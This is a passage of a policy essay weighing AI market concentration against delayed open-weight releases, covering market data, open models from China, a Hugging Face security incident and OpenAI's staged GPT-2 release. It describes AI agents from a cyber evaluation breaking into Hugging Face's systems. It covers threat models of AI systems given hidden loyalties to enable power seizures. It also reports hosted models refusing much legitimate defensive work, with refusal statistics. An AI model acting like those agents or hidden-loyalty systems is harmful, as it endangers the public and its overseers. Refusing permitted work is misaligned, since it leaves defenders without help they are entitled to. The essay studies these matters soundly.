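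So it gets harder to match the most capable current models, known as the frontier, and easier to build models somewhat behind them. The second trend is evidence for Goldstein and Salib's claim that AI is not a natural monopoly. How much it helps newcomers depends on whether customers will accept less capable models. Tully and colleagues think that customers in programming, the largest business use, care little about price and pay for performance. They estimate that Anthropic had 54 percent of that market in 2025.

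Unlike a better algorithm, a data centre can't be shared in a research paper. Epoch's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the machines it tracked, and China about 15 percent. Companies' share of the total, as opposed to that of governments and universities, had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent.

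Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when he wrote in 2026. That rate can't last long, but while it does, a company with a good model can buy the computing power for a better one out of its own sales, while a newcomer has to find investors to fund its first attempt. Google's search business had a similar loop, but rivals can train their own models on an AI model's answers, a method called distillation, whereas they could not copy the clicks that Google learned from.

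**Customer switching.** OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, despite signs of customer lock-in. In a mid-2025 survey, also by Menlo, only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider (National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 2025).

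In a market that grows this fast, a leading company can lose much of its share even if it keeps all its customers. Business spending on language models rose from 3.5 to 8.4 billion dollars in about half a year, a factor of 2.4. If every customer of a company with half the market had stayed and spent the same, and all the new spending had gone to its competitors, its share would have dropped to 21 percent. Leaders are easy to overtake while most customers have yet to choose, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether this remains true when growth slows.

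**AI that speeds up AI research.** If a developer's models help it build better models, being ahead helps it get further ahead. This mechanism worries people most, since neither search nor telephones had anything like it.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding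 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) stresses that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration within a year. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

A faster pace doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and each company's speed depends only on how good its own models are. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, always six months late. The gap in ability still grows, because at twice the old speed, six months amounts to a year of progress at the old pace. But if the follower can't speed up, perhaps because it lacks the computing power to run thousands of AI researchers, it falls further and further behind. After one year, the leader has made two years of old-pace progress and the follower one, so the gap has grown from half a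 year of old-pace progress to a year and a half.

In the first case, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses the wider gap to do something the follower can't undo six months later, while in the second it becomes permanent without such a step. Which case applies depends partly on how fast research tools and methods spread. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help others, because it had METR redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An open-weight release of a model good at research would give followers the tool, though they would still need the computers to run it.

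### Power that no court could take back

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the Oxford organisation Forethought ask what happens when AI surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Someone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse, but advanced AI could do their work.

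Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways concentration among AI developers could become dangerous. Leaders could make a whole workforce of AI systems personally loyal to them. Insiders could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then use in good faith. A few people could have exclusive access to the AI capabilities that matter for taking power. Davidson and his co-authors think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a seizure of power, and that it could happen in established democracies.

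They treat exclusive access as a problem both between AI projects, when one gets far ahead of the others, and within a leading project, when a few people control its best systems. Antitrust could in principle address the first by keeping several strong companies in the market, but it has little to offer on the second. A developer with a fifth of the customers would not worry competition authorities, even if five of its executives had sole use of an unreleased model far better than anything on sale.

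After a successful coup, the courts would answer to whoever had carried it out. This changes the algebra of the asymmetry argument. Keep the argument's assumption that misuse and concentration threaten equal harm, and suppose, as in the earlier example, that society could repair 30 percent of the harm from misuse and undo 80 percent of the ordinary harm from concentration. It could undo none of the harm from a seizure of power. If p is the part of concentration's expected harm that comes from such a seizure, the share that society could undo is

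0.8 × (1 − p),

which falls to 30 percent when p is 62.5 percent. At that point waiting has no advantage left, even if it costs nothing. A small probability is enough to get there. If ordinary concentration costs 100 units and a permanent seizure of power 10,000, a chance of about 1.7 percent will do it. These numbers are invented, and someone worried about engineered pandemics can make the same move on the other side. The comparison then turns on rare catastrophes and hardly at all on market shares.

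In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei fears that authoritarian governments could gain "permanent military superiority." That would be as irreversible as a model release. So the claim that concentration can be corrected holds, at best, for companies in a working legal system.

It doesn't follow that developers should publish weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside AI projects, audits for hidden loyalties, sharing frontier systems with several parties, and government purchases from several independent suppliers. All of these are possible without an open-weight release. Publishing a model also does nothing about a stronger one that its developer keeps private, and it helps hostile armies as well as domestic checks on power. Still, withholding weights because of doubt and relying on antitrust for the rest doesn't address this danger unless other safeguards like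 these are already in place.

### Did open weights close the gap?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model on general sale. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

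Eighteen months later, on 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for building websites. Moonshot uploaded the weights eleven days after that. No court or regulator had ordered it to release the model or the weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in the same month that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

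The effect on market shares was much smaller. In Menlo's survey, open models' share of American business use fell from 19 to 11 percent in 2025, the year R1 came out. Tully and colleagues attributed this partly to Meta's Llama models, which were still the most widely adopted open models but had fallen behind. Open models mattered more because they lowered prices and gave other companies something to build on. Todd believes that fierce competition from them pushes prices below what AI is worth to its users. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's open Qwen models for customer service, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its own model on an open one.

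Either concentration corrected itself here or open weights corrected it, depending on what let the Chinese companies catch up. At least three things could have helped them, and probably all of them did.

Some of the catching up was ordinary competition. These companies had capable engineers and money, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes sustained support from the Chinese state. They might well have competed through hosted models alone. Some of it came from openness among the followers. Moonshot based the design of its earlier K2 closely on one that DeepSeek had published, so it did not have to find out for itself what worked. The rest came from copying the leaders through distillation, which Amodei credits with bringing Chinese developers to within months of American ones.

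These explanations have different implications for withholding weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best weights private throughout and still faced competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is good evidence that one leading developer can withhold a model without shutting out competitors, particularly if they can learn from the outputs of its hosted models. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if every developer withheld its weights, because the Chinese companies that narrowed the gap released theirs.

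Chinese developers published their weights partly for commercial and strategic reasons. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces the Chinese turn to open weights back to late 2022, when American chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within weeks of each other. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* describes open weights as Beijing's hedge against those controls and a way to widen the market for Chinese chips. A company that is behind and short of chips gains users by letting other people run its model, but has less reason to do so once it catches up. Meta, once the strongest American advocate of open weights, has also become more cautious, according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. If mainly followers publish weights, openness may keep weakening the leader for as long as some company is behind and can afford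 to train models, but it could also end quite suddenly.

### Computing power and the supply of open models

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, doubt that openness does much to reduce concentration. They accept that people can inspect, reuse and adapt an open model. But anyone who wants to build a new one needs computing power, data and skilled labour on a scale that few companies have, and most people who want to run one at scale have to rent computers from those companies. Openness can even help the large firms. Meta and Google gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software most developers use to build models, and outsiders who learned these tools produced work that fitted easily into the companies' own products.

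Kimi K3 largely supports them. If each of its 2.8 trillion weights took two bytes, as in GLM-5.2, the file would be 5.6 terabytes, far too much for a hospital's own machines. The hospital would rent machines from a cloud company, but it could choose which one and switch later while keeping the same model, as GLM-5.2 customers can. The objection is therefore stronger for training new models than for using existing ones.

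If the industry is concentrated because of computing power, regulators would do more good by watching chips and cloud contracts, as the FTC staff did, than by encouraging developers to publish model weights.

Some writers think that open weights, meant as a remedy for concentration, create a new dependence. An essay in Lawfare compares Chinese open models to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies entered telephone networks abroad, and argues that the weights are useless without the infrastructure around them. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that relying uncritically on Chinese open models only replaces one dependence with another. The concern seems overstated for models already downloaded, which keep working whatever their makers do, but it is fair for the next generation, because a customer who has built everything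 around Qwen needs Alibaba to keep publishing new models.

It is now uncertain whether Alibaba and other Chinese developers will release their models openly. At a conference on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), Reuters had reported nine days earlier that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options included barring public release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as K3.

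On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls that add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and would restrict other technologies, which companies could still export if they follow the rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through programming interfaces. If officials count a free download as an export, foreigners could rent the best Chinese models but not own a copy. A Chinese developer would then have the same power to cut off its customers that Anthropic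 and the US government had in June.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. The Chinese government, however, calls it a routine revision aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), written in August before the draft appeared, points out that observers have been predicting a clampdown since R1, yet the open releases have continued.

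American rules could also reduce the supply. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalties on open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave the lead in open models to other countries. If both governments tightened their rules at once, the models already published would stay in circulation but would soon become a weak check on concentration. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, a competitor limited to K3 for a year would fall behind by about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

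## What waiting costs: the Hugging Face incident and estimates of lost savings

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The company's security team had to review a record of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had reached, and it wanted AI models to do most of the reading.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading hosted models for the investigation. The work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead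 of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did so in its fuller account of 27 July. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Fable 5 had returned with its stricter classifier on 1 July, and the agents attacked from 9 to 13 July. If that classifier did some of the blocking, a fix that Anthropic made to satisfy the US government hindered a defender within two weeks.

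### What the incident can support

The case is good evidence that a defender with its own copy of a capable model can do work that a host won't allow, but weaker evidence that withholding weights leaves defenders worse off in general.

Nobody gave the same records to two similar teams, one with an open model and one without. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that it would take matched trials to learn how often hosted models refuse such work, how long defenders wait for an exemption, and how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Commey adds that the incident does not show that publishing weights would have prevented the break-in.

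The refusals were a safeguard, which a company can change without publishing model weights. A trusted-partner arrangement like the one for Mythos 5 might have removed them if it had covered people who investigate break-ins. Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Others went further. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, told her that open source is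 the fastest way to give every defender the attackers' capabilities.

The asymmetry argument depends on how much would have been lost by delaying the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, less than four weeks before the attack ended. If it had spent six more weeks on testing, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro from the spring. The loss would then have been the difference in how well the two models read attack records. Nobody has measured that difference, and the older model might have done the job nearly as well. A fair account of a release's benefits should count only what the release adds, just as marginal risk counts only the harms it adds.

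### How often hosted models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides some systematic evidence on refusals. Researchers at the data company Scale AI studied 2,390 requests, all legitimate, that students typed while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, deflected or gave only vague advice.

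Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 percent, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6 percent. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students explained that they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6 percent of those without such an explanation. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat these explanations as a trick, because attackers use them too.

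These results fit Hugging Face's experience only in part. The models refused about a third of requests to analyse malicious software and 18.9 percent of those about responding to an incident, but none about reading logs, which is what Hugging Face was doing. But its logs were full of working attack code, so to a safeguard the task probably looked more like malware analysis. All three models also date from 2024, and the students asked them single questions, while Hugging Face had agents analyse a whole attack.

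The gap between the two hosted models is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, so a provider's policy seems to matter at least as much as whether the weights are public. A defender who has the open model's weights can also remove its remaining refusals, an advantage the study doesn't measure, but an attacker can do the same.

### What open models save

Most users of open models want a cheaper model rather than help fighting off an intrusion. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, give the most detailed estimate of how much cheaper open models are. They collected daily prices and usage from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched them with public benchmark scores. They estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1 percent of the market.

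Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, weighted by use, and open models cost $0.23. Open models reached 89.6 percent of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and at least 83 percent on three other benchmarks. The time it took an open model to match the best closed one on GPQA fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. Yet closed models still accounted for about 80 percent of the tokens processed and about 96 percent of the money spent.

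Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition among hosts. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5, for example, while 16 companies sold DeepSeek-V3.

They then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each week from June to August 2025, they identified closed models that an open model beat on both price and benchmark score, and calculated what would have happened if all the customers had switched. Average prices would have fallen by about 70 percent and average scores risen by about 14 percent. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, their middle estimate is that customers would have saved $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size and other ways of choosing the replacement model give savings of between $20.1 and $48.3 billion.

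The $24.8 billion is the estimated amount that customers could have saved, but didn't, by switching to open models that developers had already published. It doesn't measure the cost of withholding weights, because a developer who holds back its next model takes none of those savings away. If anything, the figure is a reason to doubt that publication alone will weaken the leading companies.

A second calculation in the paper comes closer to the cost of waiting. Nagle and Yue estimated that if no open models had existed, users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, or roughly $30 to $100 million a month, for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. That is the loss if every open model disappeared. Delaying one model leaves users with all the older ones, so the monthly loss should be much smaller.

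The second figure may be too low for today. It leaves out models that people run on their own machines, the pressure that cheap open models put on closed models' prices, and what engineers learn from published models or build on them. Usage has also changed since 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post by the venture investor Tunguz, puts open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in a more recent snapshot, more than three times their share in Nagle and Yue's data. OpenRouter's customers switch models more readily than most, so the wider market has probably moved less.

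However, lost savings overstate the loss to society. When a customer pays $1.86 for something that could cost $0.23, most of the difference goes to the closed provider. Society loses mainly where the higher price stops someone from using a model. The transfer still matters for concentration, because the leading developers can spend the money on building the next model.

### Cheap for attackers too

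The same low prices also help people who want to break into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cost of running open and closed models on hacking tasks. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first column of figures gives the cost of a run of 100 million tokens, and the second gives the average cost of shorter tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

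| Closed model / open model | Same-length run of the simulated attack | Tasks both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | about $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

For the price of one run with Opus, someone could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro. The runs are equally long, but V4-Pro got less far through the network than Opus 4.5 did. The second column is therefore the fairer comparison, and in it the open models are between 2.5 and 45 times cheaper. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so the actual costs may differ. The simulated network also had no one defending it.

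Defenders searching their own systems for flaws can use the same cheap model as attackers searching everyone's. Whether the low price helps one side more depends on each side's other costs. Commey notes that it is often cheaper to generate possible attacks than to check every repair, and that a repair protects nobody until people install it. AISI's prices don't include the attacker's work of breaking into a real target or the defender's work of fixing it. A developer who counts cheap access as a benefit of release also has to count it as a harm, at least for abilities that both sides can use.

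### Postponed and lost benefits

Waiting to publish a model delays some benefits and permanently prevents others. If a later release means a hospital starts using the model to summarise patient records in June instead of March, it loses three months of use but is then as well off as it would have been. Only the benefits that never arrive, even after publication, are irreversible in the sense that matters for option value.

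Customers can become locked in to closed models during the wait. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* quotes Frank Nagle on why companies that already use a closed model seldom leave it. "People build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model," he says, and switching may be cheaper in the long run but costs money at first. This supports the view that a delay can have lasting effects. Nagle is also the chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, but his point suggests that his own $24.8 billion estimate is too high, since it leaves out switching costs.

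A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month, and would have chosen an open model at Nagle and Yue's average price, pays $16,300 more each month for the closed model. If the developer publishes the open model three months late and the company switches at once, the delay costs the company about $49,000. If the company has by then built its software around the closed model and stays for another two years, the cost is about $440,000, and nine-tenths of that comes after the delay has ended. The monthly volume is invented, and the example assumes that the open model would have served the company just as well.

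A start-up that can't afford a closed model may never open, or may open after a competitor has taken the market. This loss is the hardest to count because nobody keeps a record of companies that were never founded. Perplexity and Cursor built products on open models, so these models do help start-ups, but a delay of some weeks might not have stopped either company, since older open models would have been available. A delay of two years, or one with no end date, is much more likely to cause such losses.

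If Hugging Face had needed GLM-5.2 in July and Z.ai had published it in August, the model would have come too late for that incident, and a later release could not have undone the theft of data already copied. But a delay may also prevent attacks by people who would have used the weights, and those attacks would have been just as permanent. The net effect depends on how many attacks defenders would have stopped with the model and how many it would have made possible, and neither number is known.

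Lasting losses of this sort count against waiting, as entrenchment does. The earlier option-value example already counts the benefit missed during the delay, and waiting remains the better choice there until the delay also destroys about 41 percent of the benefit that would have followed publication. A delay of a month or two seems unlikely to destroy that much for a model with good substitutes. It might do so for a model far ahead of every other open one, published when customers are choosing suppliers for years to come.

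### Dependence on a few firms

Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that if open models stay behind the frontier, anyone who needs the best AI has to rent it from a few firms and can't inspect it, adapt it or keep their data from those firms. Estimates of monthly savings don't capture this objection to waiting. OpenAI had just published its first open language model in half a decade, two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a hosted model. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones to itself. Brooks saw the companies converging on an unspoken rule that open models should stay behind the frontier.

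After the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the Trump administration to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They had no copy of either model to fall back on. A month later, Hugging Face's providers wouldn't let it fully use a model it needed, but it had a fallback because a Chinese company had published a model.

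Brooks also thinks the developer's safeguards are only one defence among many. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. He wants governments to restrict powerful open models only when there is strong evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply. He also wrote that even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage, a claim that now looks weaker for hacking. AISI reports that two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

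Brooks's argument is strongest against a gap that nobody plans to close, because a short delay with a known end creates much less dependence. In Nagle and Yue's data, users in early 2025 already waited about 13 weeks for an open model as good as the best closed one. Four more weeks for testing would have made that 17, the same wait as half a year earlier. Brooks would accept a rule that developers obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a body like CAISI or AISI and document their reasons. Such an evaluation takes time, so he accepts some delay. He disagrees with the cautious side mostly about how long it should be and who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive.

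This answer only partly resolves his worry. If every developer holds back every model for four weeks, open models are always four weeks further behind, and that delay matters more when models improve faster. It hardly affects a company that can work with last quarter's model, but a company whose competitors win by having the newest model stays dependent on whoever sells it.

The main case for the delay is that defenders can use it. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. Hugging Face had access to some of the best closed models in July, but the models refused much of the work. A delay protects people only if defenders can use the hosted model in the meantime, on real attack data and without waiting days for permission. A developer who asks the public to wait for the weights could arrange that access first.

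## The first staged release: GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in steps over almost nine months, while giving four research groups early access. The model is long obsolete. Willison quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 could train a model with a better score for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. But the case is still useful because OpenAI documented the delay in detail and the outcome is now known.

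### Four sizes in 264 days

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

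OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the consequences. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May, so it worked out the plan as it went.

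| Date in 2019 | Weights in the published model | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A model agreement for sharing weights with researchers; a report on social impacts |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

The last step came 264 days after the announcement, according to the date in Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

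Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Larger models write more reliably, so they are probably easier to misuse, and OpenAI wanted to learn from the small ones before deciding about the large ones. Staging a release has option value because the developer takes the most dangerous step last, when it knows most. A small model can't be recalled either, but a mistake with it does less damage. Staging is worth the trouble only if each stage produces evidence about the next one and the developer would stop if the evidence were bad.

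### What OpenAI and its partners studied

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how convincing GPT-2's news articles were. They gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable of 20 attempts. About 66 percent of readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible. The figure was about 75 percent for the two larger versions, statistically similar to that for the real articles. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

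In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selection with an automatic filter, which is closer to how a spammer would work. In November, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest.

GPT-2's text proved difficult to detect. OpenAI's simple detector, published in May, could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88 percent of the time, but the largest model's only 74 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. By November a stronger detector reached about 95 percent, still below the 99.9 to 99.99 percent that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would need.

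Suppose a website has 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by GPT-2, and checks them all with a detector that is right 95 percent of the time. The detector would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 posts written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be false positives. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten.

Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced propaganda fairly consistent with each ideology. Detectors recognised only a small share of it, but the researchers thought that flagging even one or two percent of an account's posts would justify suspicion, because human writing was almost never flagged.

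OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found people talking about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody who had written code for it. Those discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning, and OpenAI suspected that press coverage had prompted the discussion. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

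### Could any of this have stopped the last step?

In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan for the largest one. It did not say how bad the findings would have to be. Several findings were bad. People believed the generated texts, detectors fell far short of what OpenAI thought necessary, and extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI said the credibility results made it "generally more cautious", but it published the 774-million model in the same post.

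In November OpenAI counted the small rise in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to publish. By the logic of marginal risk this is correct, because anyone could already use the 774-million model. But OpenAI had created that baseline by releasing the model three months earlier. Compared with the 355-million model, the largest one public before August, the rise was 0.84, more than four times as much. A developer that compares each stage only with the previous one can end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of steps that each look small.

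The partners had access to the unpublished versions, so OpenAI could have learned most of this without publishing anything. The smaller models were also a poorer guide to the larger ones than OpenAI had assumed. Detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on a larger model's, so OpenAI trained its detector on output from the largest. Only by publishing the smaller models, though, could OpenAI see what strangers would do with them. If a criminal group had run a large spam campaign with the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI would have had a good reason to hold back the last version.

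Nine months of watching forums was still a weak test. Solaiman and colleagues warned that easy-to-use interfaces could make misuse possible for unskilled people, and that nobody could predict when. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looks back on his time as OpenAI's policy director and thinks this is roughly what happened, because the most disruptive uses spread once companies offered very simple ways to use much better models. He also regrets that OpenAI imagined what a technically skilled organisation like itself might do with GPT-2, when few such organisations exist.

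### The Brown University copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers. His copy was also poor. In *Addendum* he reports an error score of 43.79 on a standard test of predicting text, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2, and doubts that his copy wrote any better than the smallest model OpenAI had already published. He had about the same computing power as OpenAI, but small differences in the training setup made his copy worse.

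Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that their version scored about as well as the original on most tests. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The team adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and assembled their own training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

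They published the weights, arguing that if two beginners could do this, a huge number of other people could too, and that a model that generates fake text is also the best tool for detecting it. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that such models help defenders but replied that publishing them also enables misuse and that no detector is foolproof.

Anyone could download a close substitute for the largest GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI published it. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt the model, and until then none had published a full-size copy. The delay could work only as long as every capable group agreed with it. Once a copy was public, holding back the original for another two months could prevent very little harm. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released even larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give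 the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

Clark suspects that the delay encouraged the copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer. He can't prove this, but Solaiman and colleagues also say that the Brown team published partly to show that it was feasible. If he is right, the simple option-value calculation overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that the developer doesn't influence whether rivals release.

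In the earlier invented example, a rival's model brings harm but no benefit, and releasing at once is better if the chance of a rival publishing exceeds about 23 percent. A developer who put that chance at 10 percent would wait, but waiting would be a mistake if the delay annoyed enough people to raise that chance to 30 percent. The Brown copy did bring benefits, so the example exaggerates the loss, but a developer should expect a conspicuous delay to attract imitators.

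### Critics and the cost of the delay

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. Packt Hub collected some of the reactions on Twitter, where Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, who studies language generation, thought secrecy made the work look more important while preventing others from checking it. Others defended OpenAI's decision, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people would misuse their models.

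GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight tests that OpenAI ran, and OpenAI built GPT-3 and later ChatGPT by scaling up the same approach, so the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special has not held up. The complaint about fear had more merit, since Clark concedes that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support each of the dangers it listed. For instance, it had evidence on fake news but none on impersonation.

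Nobody seems to have estimated how much harm the delay did. Users probably lost little, because developers were already building code completion, writing aids and games on the smaller models. Research on bias also lost little in the final months, because OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the 774-million-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter models.

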